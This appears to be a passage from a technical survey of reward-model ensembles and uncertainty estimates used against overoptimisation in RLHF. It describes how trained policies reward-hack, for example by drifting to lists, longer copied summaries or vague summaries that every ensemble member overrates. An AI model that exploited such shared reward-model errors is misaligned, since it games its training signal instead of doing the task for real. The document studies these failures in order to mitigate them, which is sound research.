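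Zhai and colleagues take the standard deviation of the five scores, subtract its running average over earlier responses, and use the result as the penalty. A response with below-average disagreement therefore gets a small bonus. The running average is the same for all prompts, so subtracting it does not remove each member's C(x).

### Separate heads on a shared network

Members can share almost everything and keep only the final layer, or head, to themselves. If e(x, y) is the last-layer embedding and wᵢ is the weight vector of head i, then, ignoring any constant terms in the heads, two of them disagree by

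rᵢ − rⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · e(x, y).

If the embedding is fixed, plain gradient descent changes a head's weights only along directions in which the embeddings of the training pairs differ. Along every other direction, each head keeps its random starting weights. The heads therefore tend to agree on responses like those in the comparisons and to disagree on responses whose embeddings point in those other directions. *RewardUQ* uses small neural networks as heads, with a regulariser that keeps each one close to its own random starting point so that the heads still disagree on unfamiliar responses.

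The weakness of this design is that all the heads share one embedding. If the network gives a bad response nearly the same embedding as a good one, every head will score the two almost equally, and adding heads cannot help.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on a network with 1.3 billion parameters and fine-tuned them all together. The reward was the minimum of the three scores, which the formula does not centre. They compared this design with a single reward model and with three separate ones. The comparison used a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters and instruction-following data with 25% of the labels flipped.

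The gold reward rose and then fell with the single model. An ensemble of three heads and an ensemble of three separate models both largely avoided the fall, and they reached similar average gold rewards over three seeds. The heads needed one pass over the comparisons, while the separate models needed three passes each, or nine in total. The separate models did not prevent overoptimisation after only one pass each.

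This result seems more favorable to shared networks than Gleave and Irving's correlations. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the more open-ended tasks in their data. The two experiments also measured different things, and using the ensemble's minimum reward can improve a policy even if disagreement between the models is only a rough guide to error.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, also varied the training data between heads. They first trained an ordinary reward model from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They then trained five heads on a shared network and assigned each comparison to one head at random, so each head saw 20% of the data. Each head outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and its reward is a random draw from that distribution.

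The heads learn from numerical targets instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. If the ordinary reward model gives the chosen response a probability p of being preferred, that response's target is α(p − ½), where α sets the scale. The printed formula gives the rejected response the same target, which would teach the heads to score both equally, so the intended target is presumably −α(p − ½). The two targets would then sum to zero, and the loss would centre the heads and put them on a common scale.

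Yan and colleagues treat the head with the smallest σ as the most confident and call its score the nominal reward. They then train the policy on a weighted average of the nominal reward and the lowest score across all heads.

σ probably does not measure confidence in the usual sense. For a target t, the expected squared error of a random draw is (μ − t)² + σ². This is smallest at σ = 0 whether or not the mean is right, so training shrinks σ everywhere. A large σ can mean that a head has had little training on similar responses, but it does not show that the head's mean is inaccurate. This argument does not apply to the spread between the five heads, which is a separate signal.

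The nominal reward was higher for the preferred response in 75.6% of held-out comparisons, against 74.5% for a standard reward model. The two models differed in both the loss and the number of heads, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Yan and colleagues report that giving the nominal reward a weight of 0.4 instead of 1 led to a 2.42% gain after 800 steps of PPO, which appears to be a relative figure. On the 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy, the average gain was about 1.1 percentage points. Almost a third of the total gain across these benchmarks came from grade-school maths, where accuracy was 33.2% before PPO, 36.2% after PPO with the mixture, and 31.5% after PPO with the nominal reward alone.

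### What five members cost

Reward models are trained once, but they must score every response that the policy writes during reinforcement learning. The memory figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter network at two bytes per parameter.

| Source of difference | What developers train | Memory for weights | Network passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one reward model) | One full model | 14 GB | 1 |
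| Pretraining seed | Five language models from scratch, then five reward models | 70 GB | 5 |
| Fine-tuning seed or data sample | Five full reward models | 70 GB | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | Five adapters, about 1.25% of the parameters in total | 14.2 GB | 5 |
| Linear heads | One full model with five heads | 14 GB | 1 |

LoRA saves memory but not much computation while the policy trains. The members' internal activations differ from the first adapted layer onwards, so each member needs its own pass through the network. Zhai and colleagues' diversity term also takes extra time, though only while the reward models train. Heads add very little memory or computation, since a linear head on a 4,096-entry embedding adds about 4,000 parameters.

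How much compute an ensemble adds to RLHF depends on the reward model's share of the total. Yan and colleagues used 24 GPUs for PPO, and only two of them ran the reward model. Five separate reward models of that size would need ten GPUs, bringing the total to 32, or a third more. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead of ensembles prohibitive for large language models in online RLHF, but an increase of a third is hardly prohibitive, though it is substantial. The proportion would be larger with a reward model much bigger than the policy.

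### Merging the members into one model

Weight averaging also starts with several fine-tuned reward models, but combines them into one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the members from a shared pretrained model with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. The members can also start from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. They then average each weight across the members and use the result as an ordinary reward model. Training takes as much compute as training a full ensemble, but scoring requires only one model in memory and one pass per response.

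Ensemble members with the same pretraining can be merged by averaging their weights, because they stay close enough that the models on a straight line between their weights also perform well. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. The method does not work for members with different pretraining seeds, so it cannot be used on the more diverse ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues built.

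When the members' weights are close together, the merged model's score is approximately the mean of their scores. The two differ on features that only some members learn. In a simplified two-layer model, a feature that a fraction p of the members learn has weight p in the mean of their scores and p² in the merged model. Merging therefore reduces the weight of a feature that 90% of members learn from 0.9 to 0.81, and of one that 20% learn from 0.2 to 0.04. Ramé and colleagues argue that this makes the merged model less likely to memorise wrong labels. When they flipped 25% of the training labels, the merged model fitted the flipped labels less closely than the mean did and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

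On TL;DR, a policy trained with six merged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single one. The judge was a language model that had also supplied the training labels. Merging ten models delayed overoptimisation further but did not raise the peak. Two merged models beat the only ensemble tested, which used the mean of two members. Ramé and colleagues did not test WARM against ensembles that use the minimum or a variance penalty.

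Merging the reward models into one removes the disagreement that an ensemble could use to estimate uncertainty. In the example with responses A and B, a merged model would give B a score of roughly 3 and rank it above A, with no sign that one of the five models had scored it at −1. If that model was the only one that had learned to recognise B's flaw, merging would suppress that feature even more than averaging the five scores would.

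Merging the members into one model removes their disagreement, and how much is lost depends on how informative that disagreement was. WARM can merge only members with the same pretraining, and Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among such members was a poor guide to error, which suggests that little is lost. Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can matter. Their adapters also shared a pretrained model, and a policy trained on the mean of the five scores still overoptimised significantly on TL;DR, but penalising disagreement removed the problem. That penalty can't be applied to a merged model, although developers who keep the original members could still use them to score occasional samples of the policy's text and see whether disagreement is growing.

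## How one reward model can estimate its own uncertainty

A merged reward model gives only one reward per response, so its uncertainty can't be estimated from differences between ensemble members' rewards. But like any single reward model, it computes a last-layer embedding for every response. That embedding can be used to measure how closely a response resembles the ones that people compared, which is enough to estimate epistemic uncertainty with almost no extra computation. Other single-model methods predict a range of rewards for each response, but that range often reflects disagreement among people more than gaps in the data.

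### The last-layer estimate

A reward model's score is a dot product, r(x, y) = φ̂ · e(x, y), where e(x, y) is the embedding of prompt x and response y, and φ̂ is the trained weight vector of the final linear layer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) treats the reward model's error as an error in φ̂. If some ideal weight vector φ* would give the true reward from the same embedding, the error on a response is (φ* − φ̂) · e(x, y), which depends on how well the training comparisons determined the weights in the direction of e(x, y).

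A matrix M records how much training data lies in each direction:

M = λI + Σ e eᵀ.

The sum runs over the embeddings of all chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes M invertible. Zhang and colleagues then take a region that contains φ* with high probability:

(φ* − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ* − φ̂) ≤ b².

The region is narrow in directions with a lot of data and wide in directions with little. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into a limit on the error for any one response:

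|(φ* − φ̂) · e| ≤ √((φ* − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ* − φ̂)) · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) ≤ b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

The right-hand side is the last-layer estimate, **U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)**.

In a two-dimensional example with λ = 1 and b = 1, if the training embeddings add 100 to M along the first direction and 1 along the second, then M = diag(101, 2).

- A response with embedding (1, 0) lies along the well-covered direction and gets U = √(1/101) ≈ 0.10.
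- A response with embedding (0, 1) lies along the rare direction and gets U = √(1/2) ≈ 0.71.

If the reward model scores the first response at 1.0 and the second at 1.5, subtracting U gives 0.90 and 0.79, so the first response now ranks higher. With 99 more training examples along the rare direction, the second response's U would also fall to 0.10. More data reduces U, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. M doesn't depend on the labels, so a pair that splits people evenly adds as much to it as a pair on which everyone agrees.

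Label noise should affect b, but developers do not compute b in practice. When Zhang and colleagues used the uncertainty estimate in AdvPO, their method for pessimism about the policy as a whole, they tuned b by trying values of b² from 1 to 15.

The estimate takes little compute. Developers compute M⁻¹ once, and for a 4,096-entry embedding it has 16.8 million entries, which take up 67 MB at four bytes each. Estimating the uncertainty for each response then takes about 17 million multiplications, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs billions for every token it processes.

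### What the embedding leaves out

The derivation assumes the embedding contains everything needed to compute the true reward. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a theorem about infinitely wide networks, whose internal features barely change during training. The theorem also requires a positive definite neural tangent kernel, which roughly means the network distinguishes all its training inputs. Under these conditions, the true reward is a linear function of the embedding plus a leftover term with a fixed upper limit.

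The leftover term comes from *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020), which proves a similar bound for a network that learns while choosing between actions. In that bound, the term accounts for bias in the learned features. Zhang and colleagues drop it when they compare responses, because its upper limit is the same for all of them. The actual error from poor features can still differ between responses, and U does not include it.

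A network trained to predict labels can discard information it doesn't need for that task, so unfamiliar inputs can get the same embeddings as familiar ones and a misleadingly small U. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, called feature collapse, and concludes that it makes unfamiliar inputs impossible to detect from the embeddings. For example, if longer summaries usually won in the training comparisons, a reward model could give a long, padded summary nearly the same embedding as a long, informative one. The padded summary would then get a high reward and a low U.

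*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates the effect on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. When an ordinary network supplied the features, the uncertainty estimate was low even far from the training points. A residual network with limits on how much each layer could stretch or shrink its input gave high uncertainty there. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), similar regularisation also kept the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart. Reward models usually have no such regularisation.

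Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining on large amounts of text gives language models rich, general features, while the final layer depends entirely on the preference data. They cite experiments where retraining only the last layer on cleaner data made a network much less reliant on misleading cues. Those experiments show that useful information can remain in the embedding, but not that it always survives fine-tuning on preferences, or that U is large whenever the final layer uses it badly.

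### A distribution over the final weights

The Bayesian linear head arrives at almost the same formula from probability theory. It starts with a normal distribution over the final layer's weights, with mean zero and variance 1/λ in each direction, and updates it using the comparisons. The exact result has no simple form, so developers use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its width depends on how sharply the training loss curves around them. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then

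u = √(eᵀ H⁻¹ e), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, e⁺ and e⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so an evenly matched pair counts about five times as much as a pair predicted with 95% confidence.

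H uses the difference between two embeddings, while M uses the embeddings themselves. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, the chosen response has embedding (5, 1) and the rejected one has (5, −1). With λ = 1 and without the factor p(1 − p), M = diag(5001, 201) and H = diag(1, 401). For a new response with embedding (10, 0), M gives an uncertainty of 0.14 and H gives 10. The estimate from M is far too low, because a comparison provides no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value in both responses, as the first feature does here.

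The confidence region behind U has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues adapt it from a result for learners that observe the reward of each choice individually. With comparisons, changing the weight of a shared feature leaves every predicted preference the same, so the data cannot limit the error in that weight.

A normal distribution over the weights is like an ensemble with infinitely many heads on one network, so it avoids the sampling error that makes the variance of five scores unreliable. Hahami and colleagues also point out that the resulting rewards are normally distributed, so the UWO formula μ − σ²/(2β) needs no correction for skew. The uncertainty is epistemic, and it misses collapsed features for the same reason U does.

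Developers can add the method to a finished reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does so with a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people for next. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) instead applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters. Adapters change the network's internal features, so this version also covers some of the uncertainty about those features. However, it requires tracking many more weights, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) argues that the last-layer version is a good compromise between computation and accuracy.

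Both M and H require the comparisons the reward model was trained on, which developers using someone else's reward model may not have. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that needs only the reward model and the policy's responses. It suits Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

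Let A be the difference between a response's reward and that average, and let ē be the group's average embedding. The smallest change to the final layer's weights that would flip the sign of A has length

Δ = |A| / ‖e − ē‖.

A small Δ means that a slightly different reward model would have pushed the policy the other way. Subtracting ē also removes any feature that all the responses share. But Δ treats every direction alike, so two responses that score above the average by the same amount and lie the same distance from ē get the same Δ, even if one differs from ē in a well-covered direction and the other in a rare one. Δ measures sensitivity, which is only indirectly related to epistemic uncertainty.

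Ono and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter reward model on TL;DR by randomly changing all of its weights and recording how often each sign stayed the same. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with Δ, or 0.67 when they added noise to the model's input instead. Responses with larger Δ also had the same sign under the gold reward model more often. The final layer therefore gives a fair indication of how fragile the whole network's judgement is, although a robust judgement can still be wrong.

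**Dropout** randomly switches off some of a network's values. Running the final layer with several random masks gives several scores, and their standard deviation serves as the uncertainty. For a linear head with dropout rate q, with the surviving values scaled up to preserve the mean, the variance of the score is

q/(1 − q) · Σ φᵢ² eᵢ².

With a dropout rate of q = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1, the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get a standard deviation of 0.33, even if one direction has 100 times as much data as the other. The amount of data affects the result only through the trained weights. Researchers use dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but this formula gives little reason to expect the estimate to be small where data is plentiful and large where data is scarce.

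### Heads that predict a range of rewards

Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each response's reward and treat the reward as a random draw. *RewardUQ* explains that the variance pulls predicted preferences towards 50%. For example, a response whose mean reward is two points higher than another's has an 88% chance of being preferred if the rewards are fixed, but about a 73% chance if each reward has a variance of 4.

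The variance the network predicts represents noise in human judgements, so more comparisons would not reduce it. It can also be small for an unfamiliar response, because the network never learned what variance to predict there. The variance is also hard to learn from comparisons. A one-point lead with fixed rewards gives a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but a larger lead with noisier rewards can give the same chance, so a single pair cannot distinguish the two.

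The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (2025) belongs to this family. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that Lou and colleagues combine both kinds of uncertainty, using probabilistic heads to model noise and an ensemble to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Quantile heads can describe distributions of any shape, including one with two peaks for a response that some people love and others dislike. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Dorka that optimises the lower quantiles, which favours responses that few people strongly dislike. That may be a good aim, but it differs from avoiding the reward model's mistakes.

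### A conformal reward model

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, published in June 2026, combines quantiles with conformal prediction, a way to adjust prediction intervals using held-out data. The reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons, so its scores have a fixed zero. The method has four steps:

1. The network predicts K + 1 quantiles of a response's rating, which divide the distribution into K slices of equal probability. Training uses the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, a prediction one point too low costs 0.9 and a prediction one point too high costs 0.1. The median serves as the reward.
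2. For each held-out response, the method counts how many adjacent slices it needs to cover the actual rating, always using the narrowest run of slices of a given length.
3. It sets a threshold m large enough for the desired coverage. With 1,000 held-out responses and a target of 90%, m is the 901st smallest count.
4. A new response's interval is its narrowest run of m slices, and the width of that interval is the uncertainty.

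The interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time, on average, if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Training soon moves the policy's responses away from that distribution, and according to the paper, a severe shift may make the intervals less reliable. For a pessimistic score, coverage for each individual response matters more than average coverage, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited data and accurate quantiles. Even then, a wide interval may only mean that raters disagree.

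The experiments used a Llama 3 reward model with a new head and three datasets. Each method selected the half of the test responses it was least uncertain about, and the main measure was R², the share of the variation in those responses' ratings that its predictions explained:

| Dataset and rating | Random half | Deep ensemble | Best rival | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
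| UltraFeedback, overall score | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The conformal method had the highest R² on all three datasets, though by a small margin. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best rival. These scores depend on the accuracy of the predictions as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the uncertainty estimates.

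The paper also proposes giving uncertain responses less weight in GRPO, and its abstract reports less reward hacking. However, the experiments test only how well the model predicts ratings, without training a policy. The proposed weighting seems to overstate the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation, but for a normal distribution that width is 3.29 standard deviations, so the estimated variance is four times too large.

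### Can the estimate detect overoptimisation?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether U rises as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grows. For both Anthropic HH and TL;DR, they relabelled half of the comparisons with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, then mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random. A 7-billion-parameter proxy trained on the resulting data reached a validation accuracy of 69% on HH and 76% on TL;DR. They then trained a policy of the same size against the proxy for 1,500 PPO steps, with no KL penalty, to make overoptimisation as severe as possible.

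Every ten steps, they saved the policy's responses and computed the gold reward, the proxy reward and three uncertainty signals:

- the last-layer estimate from the 7-billion-parameter proxy;
- the variance across three reward models with 7 billion parameters each;
- the variance across three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, which together are roughly the size of the one proxy.

On both datasets, the last-layer estimate generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. The ensemble of three small models did worse, particularly on TL;DR, where its disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five small models did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 3-billion-parameter models were too weak to learn the preferences well.

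Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage only over ensembles of about the same total size. They included the three larger models for completeness, and the result does not show that one model's embedding is more informative than disagreement among three models of that size. The small ensemble also had two disadvantages. Its members came from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of the LLaMA models that the proxy was built on, and the formula they give for ensembles uses the variance of raw scores, which includes any differences between the members' additive constants.

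They also tried a Gaussian process, another Bayesian method, on the embeddings of 2,000 training examples. On HH, it performed about as well as the last-layer estimate. But on TL;DR, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards were still close together, so the rise would have been a false alarm.

A signal that rises during training can warn developers to stop, but penalising the right responses is harder. Without a KL penalty, the gap and the policy's distance from the reference policy both grow over a run, so almost any signal that tracks this distance would correlate with the gap. A pessimistic score also needs an estimate that distinguishes overrated responses from good ones at the same stage of training.

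### Four methods on the same benchmark

*RewardUQ* provides a broader comparison, using fixed pairs of responses. It tests four methods:

- 20 small neural-network heads on one frozen language model;
- eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head;
- dropout with 20 random masks, applied to the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy;
- a Bayesian linear head on a frozen model, with the factor p(1 − p) left out to save computation.

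The experiments started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout were tested only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of their computing demands. Each method was trained separately on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. The final test was RewardBench, which contains response pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

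The main score rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If w is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, the score is

(confident and correct)/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − (confident and wrong)/((1 − w) + 0.2w).

A model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. It is confident and correct on 50% of all pairs, and confident and wrong on 5%. Its score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.46. A model that is never confident scores zero.

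The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the 20 small heads beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. At 32 billion parameters, the small heads' confidence bounds on the general Qwen3 model became much less accurate.

The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the small heads, which use frozen embeddings, did much better with the Skywork models. With the general Qwen3 models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also train the network that produces the embeddings. A general language model's embeddings may not separate good responses from bad ones, and a method that changes only the final layer can't fix that. Most earlier work started from general models, so *RewardUQ*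 suggests that much of it could have got better results by starting from a model already trained on preferences.

The exact ranking should carry less weight because the methods used different interval settings. Intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the reward for the small heads and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. Wider intervals overlap more often, so these settings affect how many predictions count as confident.

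The researchers deliberately did not train a policy against any of these reward models, to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other factors that affect reinforcement learning. The ranking, like the calibration results, could change on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

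## What ensembles gain over one reward model, and where all members fail together

An ensemble is worth the extra compute only if a policy trained against it ends up better than one trained against a single reward model. Two studies from 2023 tested this on small models. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminated overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced it, but that a policy could still exploit errors shared by every member. Adding members does not remove a shared error, and measuring their disagreement does not detect it because they all make the same mistake.

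### Five small reward models and a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained it on 10,000 example answers to follow instructions. This policy then generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences provided the gold reward and labelled each pair. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They trained the five members of each ensemble on identical data with different fine-tuning seeds. In most experiments, each member had only 44 million parameters.

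The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. As n grew, the gold reward never began to fall with WCO or UWO, and it fell with the plain mean only when the labels were noisy.

A percentage gain in reward depends on where zero is set on the reward scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and 12,500 responses to choose from, the response chosen by the ensemble mean had a higher gold reward than a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts. The win rate was 58.3% for worst-case optimization (WCO) and 58.2% for uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO). By this measure, pessimism added very little to the gain from averaging.

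Pessimism mattered more in reinforcement learning. These are the win rates against single models of the same size, again with noisy labels:

| Rule | Best-of-n, 7M members | Best-of-n, 1.3B members | PPO, 7M members | PPO, 1.3B members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| UWO | 61.3% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

Without a KL penalty, worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) reduced overoptimisation under PPO but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2. When Coste and colleagues extended the noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level.

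In the noisy runs, the variance between ensemble members rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained on UWO, which adds a variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards responses that some members overrated.

Increasing the ensemble from three members to four made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth usually made little. Most reasonable values of λ worked well. Picking one good reward model in advance would have been hard, because validation loss did not predict which models a policy could exploit. In one best-of-n test, the model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did.

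The sample answers suggest what the gold reward measured. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeatedly wrote that the airport was a major hub. The four WCO and UWO answers avoided this repetition, but they put the same airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, so at least three were wrong. Pessimism reduced exploitation of the reward model but could not supply facts that a small policy lacked.

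### Twenty-five reward models and human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels on three tasks: TL;DR summarisation, the helpfulness half of Anthropic HH, and XSum/NLI. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward model estimated whether the article supported the summary.

On held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task and size performed almost identically. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI. The models differed much more on responses that a policy or a best-of-n search had optimised. This is called underspecification, meaning that the training data does not determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

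In a best-of-n test on TL;DR, using a 3-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries raised the average score it gave from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models with the same pretraining gave the same picks an average of 2.63, so about 11% of the apparent gain disappeared. Models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, which removed about 24% of the gain. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining. Reinforcement learning widened the differences between reward models, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

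The next table gives win rates against the supervised policy's responses for best-of-n selection with ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter reward models. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences judged the responses.

| Reward | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
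| Different pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Averaging the members' rewards usually gave the best or nearly the best results. The more pessimistic rules did slightly better only on TL;DR with smaller reward models. At 220 million parameters, for example, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

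An ensemble's advantage over one of its own members can come mostly from its larger total size. The mean of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining, 3.85 billion parameters in total, won 85.0% of TL;DR comparisons, while a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3%. On helpfulness, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 79.2% against 77.9%.

Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the reward models than best-of-n did. These are the larger model's scores for helpfulness policies trained with 220-million-parameter reward models, at three weights β of the KL penalty:

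| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Every row ends below its highest value, so all three overoptimised. As the penalty weakened, the diverse ensemble's score kept rising for longer and then fell less. With 3-billion-parameter members, the ensembles' scores were still rising at β = 0.025.

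Because the T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models, it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare responses as well. Its judgments also favored the ensembles over single reward models on both tasks. But they revealed more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs than the T5 judge had detected, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the reference policy.

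### Why the verdicts differ

The two teams measured different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues treated the gold reward model's preferences as correct by definition, so if it scored long answers higher, long answers counted as better. They then added errors by flipping labels at random, which favours no particular style. Human comparisons can contain consistent biases, such as a slight preference for length, and every ensemble member trained on those comparisons can learn and exaggerate them. An ensemble handles random errors better than these shared biases.

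The training runs also differed. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold reward as a policy moved away from its starting point over 3,000 PPO steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight for 20,000 steps, until it had roughly converged. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence. It may therefore exploit the reward model less than a converged policy at the same divergence. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the 10,000-step runs against ensembles stayed stable.

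Only one team saw the mean fail in best-of-n, and its deeper search helps explain why. By the usual formula, choosing the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the reference policy, and choosing the best of 12,500 gives 8.4. The reward models in the deeper search were also much smaller, and a quarter of their training labels were wrong. All these differences leave more errors for a pessimistic rule to correct.

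Later results have not settled which rule is best. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to compare each resulting policy with one trained on InfoRM, their own reward model. On helpfulness prompts with Mistral 7B, the mean held up better than WCO, as the InfoRM policy won 40.3% of comparisons against the mean and 55.5% against WCO. With Llama 2 7B, WCO held up better, as the InfoRM policy won 49.2% against the mean and 44.0% against WCO.

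### Mistakes that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues searched for errors that ensembles miss by looking for ways trained policies differed sharply from both the reference policy and the human comparisons. They used 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds, and trained policies against each model and against the ensemble's mean reward.

- **Helpfulness.** Answers increasingly took the form of lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After training, the share reached roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
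- **TL;DR.** Summaries trained against the ensemble doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post doubled too. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- **XSum/NLI.** Summaries became shorter and vaguer, and fewer of them contained numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that the article could contradict, so it is an easy way to score well on factual support.

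The list result is odd because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the comparisons gave no simple reason to favour them. The reward models must have learned to associate lists with some other quality, or inherited the preference from pretraining, and several learned the same association independently.

The policies' outputs left the range of the human data, and PaLM 2's win rates fell under strong optimisation, which suggest that the policies were over-optimised. The shift to lists and longer summaries did not necessarily make the outputs worse, and people were not asked to judge those changes. On XSum/NLI, ensembles gave only small improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models there led policies to the same simple strategy of writing short summaries.

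Using more varied judges may not stop a policy from exploiting the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that averaged the judgements of Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, which come from four different developers. These were general language models answering yes-or-no questions about a solution, so they had not learned from a common set of comparisons. The averaged reward was smoother than a single model's, but the policy still learned to raise it without improving its solutions. The experiment did not test taking the minimum of the judgements or penalising their variance.

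### Why agreement far from the data proves little

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move to a region where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

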